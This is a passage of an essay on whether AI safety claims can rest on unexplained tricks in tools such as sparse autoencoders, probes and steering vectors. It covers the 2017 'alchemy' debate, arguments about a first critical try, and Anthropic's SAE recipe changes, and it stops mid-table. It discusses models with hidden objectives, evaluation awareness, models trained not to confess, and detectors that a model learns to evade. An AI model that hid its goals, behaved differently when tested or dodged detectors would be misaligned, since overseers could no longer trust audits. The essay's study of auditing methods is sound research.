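# Unexplained empirical tricks in AI safety tools, and when a safety claim can rest on them

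## What counts as an unexplained trick, and the tools in question

AI developers and outside evaluators use a growing set of tools to make AI systems safer and to check whether they are safe. Some read the numbers inside a model while it runs. Others change those numbers or train the model further. Many depend on settings and procedures that their makers kept because they improved results, without explaining why.

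One such procedure is subtracting an average from a model's internal numbers before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few simpler parts, in the hope that each part will match something a person can recognise. Some researchers average the numbers over many inputs and subtract that average from the numbers for each input; others skip the step. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on a range of models and counted the parts that never came into use. Almost no parts went unused on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. On AlphaFold3, 98% of the parts were useless from the outset without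 the subtraction and under 5% with it, because a large constant offset otherwise determines in advance which parts can respond. Simon and colleagues write that people had previously used the step inconsistently and with no clear rationale for when it mattered.

Suppose a developer has run an SAE over a new model, found no sign of deception, and wants someone to sign a statement that the model is safe to release. The signer would want to know whether the team subtracted the average, whether that step matters for this model, and how anyone could tell. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) would have the signer write down what they do not understand and whether the gap matters. For most of the short history of SAEs, subtracting the average belonged on that list, though probably few people would have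 thought to include it.

### Tricks, recipes and explanations

A trick is a setting, step or component that people keep because results improved, not because a theory called for it. A recipe is the full set of tricks and settings needed to make a tool work. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI call their own procedure a recipe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Recipes can be very specific. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic restart the idle parts of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at four fixed moments in training, and set some of those parts' weights to 0.2 times the average size of the working parts' weights. They give a reason for making the weights small, but not for choosing 0.2.

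A trick is unexplained if it lacks a tested account of why it works that predicts where it will stop working. Bricken and colleagues offer "intuition and anecdotal evidence" for each of their modifications. The intuitions are sensible, but they don't meet this standard, because we can't use an untested intuition to predict which model the trick will fail on. A trick's range of validity is the set of models, data and conditions in which someone has shown that it works. For example, Simon and colleagues chose one layer to represent each model, and subtracting the average dealt with the problem at that layer in every model except Evo1, a model of genetic sequences, where about 58% of the SAE's parts were still useless after training.

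Engineers have worked with partial explanations for much longer. A design rule is a proportion, formula or limit that they follow because structures built to it have stood. They also add a margin, or factor of safety, which is extra strength or caution to cover what they do not know, such as sizing a beam for twice the expected load. Some of what makes a rule or recipe work is tacit skill, which is know-how that practitioners have not written down and may be unable to. In the contributions statement of Bricken and colleagues, the other authors find it hard to convey how much work two of their coauthors put into adjusting the algorithms and settings, which suggests that some tacit skill was involved.

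People who call a trick unexplained may mean any of three things. The first is that it has no explanation at all. Bricken and colleagues found that their SAE failed on toy problems without an adjustable offset at its input, so they added one and started it at the geometric median of the data (a kind of average less affected by extreme points). Gao and colleagues did the same and cited them for it. Later Anthropic work left the step out, according to Simon and colleagues. None of these teams had an explanation that the next could use to judge whether it was safe to drop the step.

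People may also hold a wrong explanation. Most remedies for the idle parts were based on the assumption that something went wrong during training, and Simon and colleagues similarly expected extreme values to spoil training gradually. The damage turned out to be there before training began. A wrong explanation is arguably worse than none, because people act on its predictions.

A trick can also be unexplained because nobody has tested which parts of a recipe matter. The usual test is an ablation, which removes one part of the method to see how much it contributed. Bricken and colleagues state that they "do not provide rigorous ablation experiments", because they had introduced their modifications at different times and the modifications could interact. Gao and colleagues did run ablations, and found that one of their choices of starting weights did slight harm by itself and made no difference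 in combination with another. Ablations don't explain why a step matters, so a team can establish that it is indispensable on GPT-2 without knowing what to expect on AlphaFold3.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes. A language model computes a list of activations at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a single number in the list is usually hard to interpret. For example, Bricken and colleagues found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

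The leading guess about why is the superposition hypothesis. On this view a network represents more concepts than it has numbers in the list, by giving each concept a direction, that is, a fixed pattern across the whole list. The directions overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few are in use at once. Researchers train SAEs to undo the overlap. If x is the list of activations, the SAE does two calculations:

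Encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a table of weights W, adds a second offset c, and replaces every negative result with zero, which is all that "ReLU" means. The result z is a longer list than x, with zeros in most places. The decoder uses z to rebuild the activations as x̂. Each column of D is a feature: one direction in the SAE's dictionary, hoped to match one concept. Starting b at the average of the data is how researchers usually build the subtraction in. Training then adjusts all of these weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

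Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features activate or as they activate more strongly. The number λ sets the balance between them, and researchers choose it by trial and error. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

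In a toy case with two activations, let the average be (100, 0) and the input (103, 4), so that subtracting the average leaves (3, 4). Let the dictionary hold three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Switching on the first two at strengths 3 and 4 rebuilds (3, 4), and so does switching on the third alone at strength 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the encoding (0, 0, 5). If the third direction happens to match "this text is in French", a researcher can read the concept and its strength from the encoding. An encoder that takes the dot product of (3, 4) with each direction produces the same encoding under TopK with k = 1, because the scores are 3, 4 and 5 and TopK keeps only the highest. Without the subtraction, the scores would be 103,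 4 and 65, and the first feature would score highest for every input near the average.

The other two would then be dead features, which never activate on any input and so waste capacity. In practice, researchers count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for a large number of tokens; Gao and colleagues used 10 million. With countermeasures, 7% of the 16 million features in their largest SAE were dead, compared with up to 90% when they took none.

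A dictionary with no dead features can still lose much of the information in a model's activations. When Gao and colleagues fed that SAE's reconstructed activations back into GPT-4, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, although they add that confused concepts can still be useful.

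### Probes, steering vectors and model organisms

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as deception. They collect activations from labelled examples, say honest and dishonest answers, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. Probes are simpler than SAEs, but researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for. Probes also detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. If all the dishonest examples involved role-play, the probe might detect role-play instead of dishonesty.

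A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. One use is to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can tell it is a test. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on that model's abilities and risks, researchers probed for internal representations of evaluation awareness, suppressed them, and examined the effect in scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving.

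One way to test whether such a tool works is to try it on a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the flawed behaviour, and searches of the training data.

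Building a good model organism takes skill of its own. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of them, includes training to stop the models from confessing, since a flaw that a model admits to when asked is too easy to find. The training that instills the flaw also has to work. Before using thirteen AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each one showed its flaw on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and did so far more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so a tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

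### Two distinctions

Alignment training changes a model to make it follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and generally behave as its developers intend. Interpretability, the study of a model's internals, and auditing, the systematic search for hidden flaws, produce evidence about a model. Other people can still examine a model whose alignment training used an unexplained trick. But when an interpretability or auditing tool uses one, they may only be able to check its results against another tool that has unexplained tricks of its own.

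Some tools can serve either purpose. A steering vector changes the model if the developer leaves it on after release, and produces evidence if investigators use it in an experiment, as they did with Sonnet 4.5. A detector can lose its value as evidence if developers train a model until the detector stops firing, because the training may have removed the flaw or only taught the model to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that this kind of contamination was small.

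Some tricks only save computing. Gao and colleagues wrote special code that skips the zeros in z, which makes training faster and should not change the result. For a similar reason, they used batches of 131,072 tokens where earlier teams had used 2,048 or 4,096, but it is less clear that this leaves the result unchanged. When they trained SAEs on GPT-2 until improvement stopped, the loss was about the same whatever the batch size, provided the other settings were right. With a fixed amount of computing, batch size made a substantial difference, and their 16-million-feature SAE needed too much computing to train until improvement stopped. A trick that is harmless in a small experiment may therefore affect the result in a large one, and even an equal loss does not guarantee the same features.

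Other tricks change what the researcher sees. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching feature in SAEs trained on ESM3, a protein model. With 8,192 features, the SAE captured 73 concepts without mean subtraction and 127 with it. Someone using only the first SAE could not have told from its features that there was more to find. The choice of training text can have a similar effect, in a case more relevant to safety. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs that generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests when trained on a language model's ordinary training text, but had them when trained on text in chat format.

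### Modest and strong safety claims

A safety claim is a statement that a system is safe in some particular respect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan date the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They think AI developers have so far borrowed the term more than the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: an argument, evidence, an objective, and a scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. The scope of a case that depends on a tool cannot be wider than the tool's range of validity unless other evidence covers the difference.

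"This filter catches most known attacks" is a modest claim. A tester can check it by running the known attacks and counting how many the filter catches, and it hardly matters for this check why the filter works. Developers regularly publish claims of this kind. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

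"This model has no hidden objective" is a much stronger claim. Nobody can list all the objectives a model might have, so the claim depends on a search that found nothing, and that result is only as strong as the searchers' ability to find a hidden objective if there were one. Anthropic treats the search result and the ability to detect separately in its claims about Claude Opus 4.6, which the evaluation organisation METR sets out in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 review* (2026). One claim is that the assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Another is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment like this one.

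The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use, external testing and interpretability, so its conclusion does not depend on any single method. But according to the model's system card, Anthropic did try out SAE features as practical tools in the assessment. If an SAE has no live feature for a given goal, its output would look the same whether or not the model had that goal.

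## Arguments over whether a tool must be understood before it is trusted

An auditor who can't tell whether an SAE would reveal a hidden goal could wait until somebody explains the tool, or could rely on its test results. Machine learning researchers publicly debated a more general version of this choice in 2017. People working on AI safety have since taken up the debate with more at stake, and philosophers of science had already debated the same question about other instruments for decades.

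### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, "Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks", Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert* (2018), he credited alchemists with inventing metallurgy, dyes and modern glass-making, but added that they also believed they could make gold and that leeches cured diseases. Their methods gave them no good way to tell which beliefs to keep. Rahimi thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that govern health care.

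Some listeners took the speech as a call for more theory. Recht and Rahimi (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, replied that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like those physicists run to understand complicated systems, and that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort. One of the talk's examples shows why such investigation is useful. A model had broken after a change in how the software rounded numbers, which made the training method seem alarmingly fragile. A colleague then traced the failure to Adam, a popular rule for adjusting a network's weights. Adam has a setting β₂, usually 0.999, and at training step t it divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so Adam was dividing by zero. Recht and Rahimi conceded that this was an ordinary software bug and less serious than their other examples.

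The addendum also observes that researchers adjust the design of a network until the usual training rules can fit it. The designs they keep therefore suit those rules, and a different rule that trains them faster can give worse results on new data. The same could happen to an SAE recipe that a team develops by trial and error, because the team picks each step to suit one model and the other steps.

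Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. His best argument, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, is that insisting on theory can make researchers give up methods that work. Neural networks generally converged in training, but nobody could guarantee that they would. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with convenient proofs. He compares these researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else. Slow computers and small datasets probably contributed too, but given what neural networks have done since, abandoning them set the field back considerably.

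LeCun also argues that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. He says the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science.

The steam engine is the best example of a tool that people used before they had a theory of how it worked. Thomas Newcomen was using one to pump water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. The telescope is nearly as good an example. Dutch spectacle-makers had it by 1608, and Johannes Kepler explained how its lenses worked together in 1611, then used the explanation to design a better one. Radio is a poor example because the theory came first. James Clerk Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich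 Hertz produced them in the 1880s, before Guglielmo Marconi built a business on them. Radio did precede information theory, but that theory is about how much information a channel can carry, and nobody needed it to know that radio would work. The computer is a poor example for the same reason, since Alan Turing described a universal computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built one.

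The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a mathematical theory that could tell them what shape to make a wing. But after finding the published figures on lift unreliable, they had built a wind tunnel and measured many small model wings. So the aeroplane did come before the theory, as LeCun says, and it came out of the kind of experiments that Recht and Rahimi were asking for.

These five cases are all inventions that turned out well, so they don't show how often people were wrong to rely on something they didn't understand. LeCun is also explaining how inventions come about, not when to depend on them, so someone could accept all five cases and still consider an early steam boiler too dangerous to stand near.

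The two sides were not very far apart. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the field, but mostly wanted simple experiments and theorems that would teach newcomers what people like LeCun know by intuition. LeCun agreed that understanding is good. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) sides with LeCun when the goal is a method that works, but adds that someone who wants understanding may do well to start with what theory can already explain and work outwards. Nobody proposed giving up neural networks, but the two sides still disagreed about how much effort should go into justifying methods. The year after the exchange, Rahimi and several colleagues made modest suggestions, such as running ablations on new algorithms.

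More effort to explain methods would not help if it produced bad explanations. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complain that researchers often fail to separate explanation from speculation. An author states an intuition about why a method works as fact, and later authors cite it as established. This happened with the original account of batch normalisation, a widely used training step. Lipton and Steinhardt don't object to speculation itself. They praise the paper on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a section labelled as motivation, where readers can tell that it is untested.

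### The argument from having no second try

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI, makes a much stronger version of Rahimi's complaint. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) writes that AI researchers used to look for a theory of how minds work, but that most have given this up in favour of training enormous networks. He thinks the prospects for aligning AI that is smarter than people are dim without a science of how minds work.

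Soares argues that whatever people learn about how a model works will also help them make it more capable, probably before it helps them align it. He also argues that regulators will not be able to distinguish real solutions from fake ones. One company will report that its model rarely says bad words, another that its model can't yet deceive people in tests, and a third that it has arranged for its AIs to inform on each other. Officials with no theory of their own will have nothing to check these reports against. For Soares, real understanding would mean that researchers could write small programs by hand that do parts of what trained networks do, and could predict strange failures in advance. Several teams with that ability would have competing accounts. This standard is demanding, but it is similar in kind to requiring that an explanation of a trick predict where the trick will stop working.

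The remaining obstacle is that a theory has to work on the first critical try. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of a town to see how he behaves. He may behave well because the townspeople can still throw him out. He has never been able to send the army to intimidate parliament, so you have not learned what he would do with that power. An AI that could overpower everyone would be in a similar position. Its developers would need a theory of how it thinks to predict from their test results how it would behave once it had that power.

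Soares expects that even a good theory could fail at this point, and gives Newtonian mechanics as an example. Newton's formula for momentum has to be multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For a satellite moving at 8 km per second, this correction is less than one part in a billion, but at half the speed of light it is 15%. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Soares concludes that people should attempt only tasks well inside a theory's range, as with the satellite, and preferably find a way to avoid the problem altogether. By this argument, understanding a tool is necessary for trusting it but may not be enough.

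Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for understanding a tool before trusting it in "An Alchemy, Not a Science", a chapter of their book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They regard alchemy as a field in its infancy, and no disgrace, since most engineering begins that way. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, which the book's online page *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* describes as part of how submarine engineering matured. But they argue that AI alignment can't mature like this, because all the testing happens while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and the methods have to work once it is strong enough that it would succeed if it tried. An essay titled *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the comparison with space probes, which engineers can't repair by hand after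 launch, even if they can send software updates. NASA lost the Viking 1 lander in 1982 after sending it an update that overwrote the data for pointing its antenna. Engineers can still land probes on Mars because they have an excellent theory of orbits to calculate with and add margin for what it doesn't cover.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that there is a long continuum, not a sharp line, between powerless agents and agents that could take over the world. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. They place Microsoft in the middle of the continuum, since nobody can simply switch it off but it can't conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle region, where developers can observe problems and correct them. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more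 controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone solving alignment, because OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and patched it. This is probably the best defence of unexplained tricks in alignment training, since it doesn't matter much why a patch works if developers can see whether it works and replace it if it fails.

The continuum seems plausible, but it is not enough to support Barnett and colleagues' argument. Developers can only patch problems that they notice, and an AI that could sometimes resist control might also sometimes be able to hide a problem. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 includes only problems that came to light. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that lessons from weaker systems will not be enough for stronger ones, and they argue for it largely by analogy. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory that makes no testable predictions about present systems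 can't gain support from those systems.

### Partial understanding and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks compute their outputs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team says it has changed course after disappointing progress. It argues that "partial understanding sufficed" for the most useful results so far. For example, Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet a simple steering vector suppressed enough of its evaluation awareness to expose misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed.

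To avoid fooling itself, the team uses proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for the real goal. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team came to value such tasks through its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant for the usefulness of the tool. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected a probe built from a few understandable SAE features to be more robust than an ordinary probe, and so to do better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. SAEs did prove useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

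Here a sensible rationale led to a wrong prediction, and the team would not have discovered this by refining the rationale. The pragmatic position is still compatible with seeking explanations, because a proxy task can test one, and Recht and Rahimi would presumably approve of such a test. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply.

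The team also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions and fail on strategic deception. Researchers can rarely study the real goal directly, because future models will differ in kind from current ones. Soares describes a similar gap between the tests and the real thing, but he wants to stop, while the team looks for better proxies. The pragmatic position is more convincing as advice about research than as a basis for approving a model, because a researcher misled by a proxy loses some months, while a signer misled by one releases the model.

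Nguyen makes a similar distinction in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing can substitute for understanding when developers want a system to do something, because they can measure its performance and improve the score. Alignment also concerns what a system must not do, including in conditions absent from its training, and Nguyen thinks this requires understanding.

### Instruments that people trust without a full theory

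The philosopher Ian Hacking made the best-known case for trusting an instrument without a theory of how it works in "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981). Most biologists who use microscopes know little optics. Even experts misunderstood how a microscope forms an image until Ernst Abbe's work in the 1870s, but most earlier observations held up after the theory changed.

Hacking's main argument for trusting microscopes is that physically different instruments agree. An electron microscope shows small dense bodies in blood platelets, which might be artefacts of the instrument. But a fluorescence microscope, which works by a different physical process, shows the same pattern of dots. It would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes produced identical artefacts. He also describes tiny labelled grids, which manufacturers make by drawing a large grid and shrinking it photographically.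 People who look at one through a microscope see the letters that were drawn, so they know the microscope shows at least the letters correctly.

Model organisms are the nearest thing in AI safety to Hacking's grids, because researchers know which flaw they put in. Agreement between independent methods is harder to get. An SAE and a probe both look for directions in a model's activations, so they could easily share a mistake. An SAE and a search of the training data are more independent. Bacteriologists learned how much independence matters from mesosomes, pouch-like structures that many laboratories saw in electron microscope images of bacteria. Researchers eventually concluded that the laboratories agreed because they had all prepared the cells with chemicals that created the structures.

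Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend a similar kind of trust in "Grounds for Trust" (2018) for computer simulations, which may involve far more calculations than any person could follow. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher can still be justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation reliably gives correct results. They list four sources of evidence for reliability: checking the program and comparing its output with measurements, testing whether the result holds in different models, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

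The most troublesome objection for AI tools is an old objection to reliabilism in general, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman call the generality problem. Any process belongs to many types, and these can have different success rates. Suppose a team wants to use mean subtraction on a new model of genetic sequences. The team could count this as use on a neural network, where the step has mostly worked, or as use on a genetic model, where it left more than half of Evo1's features useless. Past results don't settle which comparison is right. To choose, the team needs some idea of why the step works, which is part of the understanding that reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary.

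Simulations also have advantages over SAEs. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, and they start from equations that physicists have tested independently. Researchers testing SAEs have no comparable supply of models whose hidden objectives arose naturally and are already known. A reliabilist can fairly reply that explanations also deserve only as much trust as their tests support.

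### A false theory with lasting results

An explanation may also be useful without being true. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Tom Henighan recalls the theory that heat is a massless substance called caloric, which repels itself and so spreads from hot objects to cold ones. The theory accounted for most of the measurements people could make at the time.

Believers in caloric also reached some results that still hold. Newton had calculated the speed of sound as √(p/ρ), where p is air pressure and ρ is density. This gives about 280 metres per second at freezing point, but the measured speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that a sound wave heats the air as it compresses it, too quickly for the heat to escape, and that the extra pressure speeds up the wave. The corrected formula is √(γp/ρ), where γ is about 1.4 for air, and it gives 331. Carnot used caloric to argue that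 the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on its two temperatures. This is correct, but his proof wrongly assumed that the engine uses up no heat, and Rudolf Clausius later repaired it.

Henighan concludes that the superposition hypothesis may turn out to be false and still be "correct enough" to help with safety. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such ideas felicitous falsehoods. If an SAE reveals a feature for deception, and changing that feature changes how the model behaves, the finding remains valid even if the hypothesis is false. But Henighan's conclusion doesn't extend to a search that finds no such feature, because inferring that the model isn't deceptive then depends on deception having its own direction, which could be false.

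### What the positions disagree about

Much of this disagreement is factual, starting with whether tricks carry over to new models. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on most patches carrying over, or at least failing visibly, while Soares expects them to fail when it matters most. The record is mixed. Mean subtraction failed on Evo1, and nobody had a way to predict that it would. Nguyen notes that an algorithm's performance depends heavily on settings that researchers choose by search and intuition. But some regularities have held over a very wide range without a full explanation, such as the scaling laws that relate a network's loss to its size, data and computing power.

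People also disagree about whether tests reveal failures. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. For example, one image classifier might recognise cows and another the grass they usually stand on. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal the difference, but only if a tester thought of it. Soares worries about situations that testers can't create at all. Evaluation awareness is a further problem, because a model may recognise the situations they do create as tests.

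It is least clear how much reliability an explanation adds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that seeing inside models would help developers set bounds on the errors a model could make. Nguyen is more cautious, because several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour and researchers propose many of them only after observing it. For SAEs, at least, a fairly cheap experiment could test how much an explanation helps. One group of researchers would get the record of where mean subtraction has worked, another would get the explanation from Simon and colleagues, and both would predict the share of dead features in models that neither group has seen.

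## What developers' own notes say about their recipes

Running that experiment would first require a record of which steps people had used, on which models and why. For SAEs, the closest thing to such a record is a series of informal updates from Anthropic's interpretability team. The team asks readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and it is unusually frank about what it didn't understand. Several updates describe the same recipe at different dates, so readers can also see what happened to each trick.

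### Resampling and ghost grads

The ReLU in the encoder makes a dead feature hard to revive. A feature with a score of −3 before the ReLU outputs 0, and it would still output 0 if the score rose to −2.9. Training changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the loss, so a feature whose score is negative on every input stays dead. Researchers took much longer to explain why so many features end up with negative scores on every input.

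In their October 2023 recipe, Anthropic's researchers restarted dead features, a step they called resampling. At each restart, they listed the features that had not activated in the previous 12,500 training steps. They then measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the loss. They gave each dead feature the direction of its input, so that features tended to restart where the SAE was doing badly.

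This is a sensible reason to favour inputs with a high loss, but not to square the loss. Resampling worked better than doing nothing or restarting the features with random weights. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training failed if the team resampled too often. Despite these problems, *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* followed Anthropic's approach, including resampling dead features "according to their wacky scheme".

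In January 2024 Anthropic announced a replacement called ghost grads. (A gradient is the signal that tells training which way to move each weight.) After the SAE has rebuilt the activations in the usual way, some error e = x − x̂ is left over. The features that have not activated for 2 million tokens now make a separate attempt to rebuild e, with the exponential function in place of the ReLU. Since exp(−3) is about 0.050 and exp(−2.9) is about 0.055, a small change in the score now makes a difference. The method scales the combined output of the dead features, g, to half the length of e, and adds a term to the loss:

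Total loss = ordinary loss + s‖e − g‖²

The multiplier s makes the new term as large as the ordinary reconstruction error. Because g is always shorter than e, training tends to make the dead features stronger, which revives them. Any fraction below one would have this effect, and the team gives no reason for choosing a half.

The team found that ghost grads left very few dead features, and often none. SAEs trained this way did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features. The method roughly doubled the compute required, but the team thought this worthwhile because more than half the features in a very large SAE could be dead even with resampling.

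A month later Anthropic reported a bug in its code that had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads had acted on all of them. When the team removed the bug, the training loss got worse. The intuition behind the method is that it rescues dead features, which gives no reason to expect a benefit from treating live ones in the same way. The team also reported that ghost grads had greatly improved models with one layer but had made little difference in first experiments on larger ones. It wrote that it lacked "a great understanding of why and when ghost grads helps".

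In March 2024 Anthropic stopped recommending ghost grads and some other recent modifications, because they no longer gave a meaningful improvement after the team made further changes, including bug fixes. By April Anthropic was using neither resampling nor ghost grads, because less than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training.

Ghost grads lasted about three months. The January result may have been correct for the team's recipe at the time, but it stopped holding when the rest of the recipe changed, even though the team was still training SAEs on the same kind of model. So a trick's range of validity has to include the other steps used with it, because a bug fix elsewhere in the code can make an ablation out of date.

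According to the April update, the team generally welcomed a change to the recipe if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it left the loss about equal and simplified the recipe. The team tested changes on SAEs of different sizes and on several models, which is a better test than a single run. But it acknowledged that it had worked only on lowering the loss, which was not its ultimate goal. Large changes could also leave the loss almost the same. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many features changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but reduced the number of active features by 30%.

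### The return of the tanh penalty

A trick can also lower the loss and make the tool worse. The usual sparsity penalty causes shrinkage, which means that the SAE underestimates the strength of active features. Suppose a single feature is active and should have a strength of 5. The loss is (5 − z)² + λz, where z is the strength the SAE assigns and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the feature gets a strength of 4.5, because the smaller penalty outweighs the added error.

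In February 2024 Anthropic described an attempt to avoid this by replacing λz with (A/B) tanh(Bz). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steadily near zero and then levels off at 1. With A = B = 1, the new penalty has a slope of about 1 for a barely active feature, like the old one. At a strength of 5 the slope is about 0.0002, so the SAE settles on 4.9999.

The tanh penalty was a success by the usual measures. For a given number of active features, the rebuilt activations preserved more of the language model's performance, often by a wide margin. But the features were much harder to interpret. Many more of them were active on a large share of the text, in some cases over 10% of it. The team varied A and B widely and could not fix the problem. It considered whether the ordinary penalty keeps features rare by continuing to push down on strong activations. If the simplest version of this theory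 were right, a strong enough tanh penalty should also have removed the frequent features, but it didn't. The team put the idea aside as no longer promising.

Eleven months later, in January 2025, Anthropic published a recipe with a tanh penalty. The researchers mention the penalty only as a difference from the Google DeepMind method they were building on. They don't say why they went back to the penalty or whether the frequent features had gone away.

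They may well have gone away, since much of the recipe had changed. There is also a direct remedy. For *Gemma Scope 2*, a Google DeepMind release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added a second penalty on features that activate too often. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every feature that was active more than 10% of the time. But anyone who adopts the January 2025 recipe for an audit would have to check for such features themselves, and would only know to check if they had read the update from the year before.

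### Sorting the January 2025 recipe

The January 2025 recipe replaces the ReLU with JumpReLU, which passes on a feature's score if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training learns a separate threshold for each feature. Because the output jumps at the threshold, there is no slope for training to follow, so the recipe substitutes an artificial one within a window of width ε around the threshold. To prevent dead features, it adds a "pre-act loss", a small penalty on features that don't activate. The coefficient of this penalty is λ_P, and that of the tanh penalty is λ_S.

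The table sorts 26 settings by the reason the authors give in the note. "Derived" means they argue for the setting or its rough size, "measured" means they point to results, and "believed" means they say they think or believe something about it.

| Reason given | Number | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | 3 | Scaling the activations to a standard average length; the rough size of λ_P; rescaling the features to length 1 after training |
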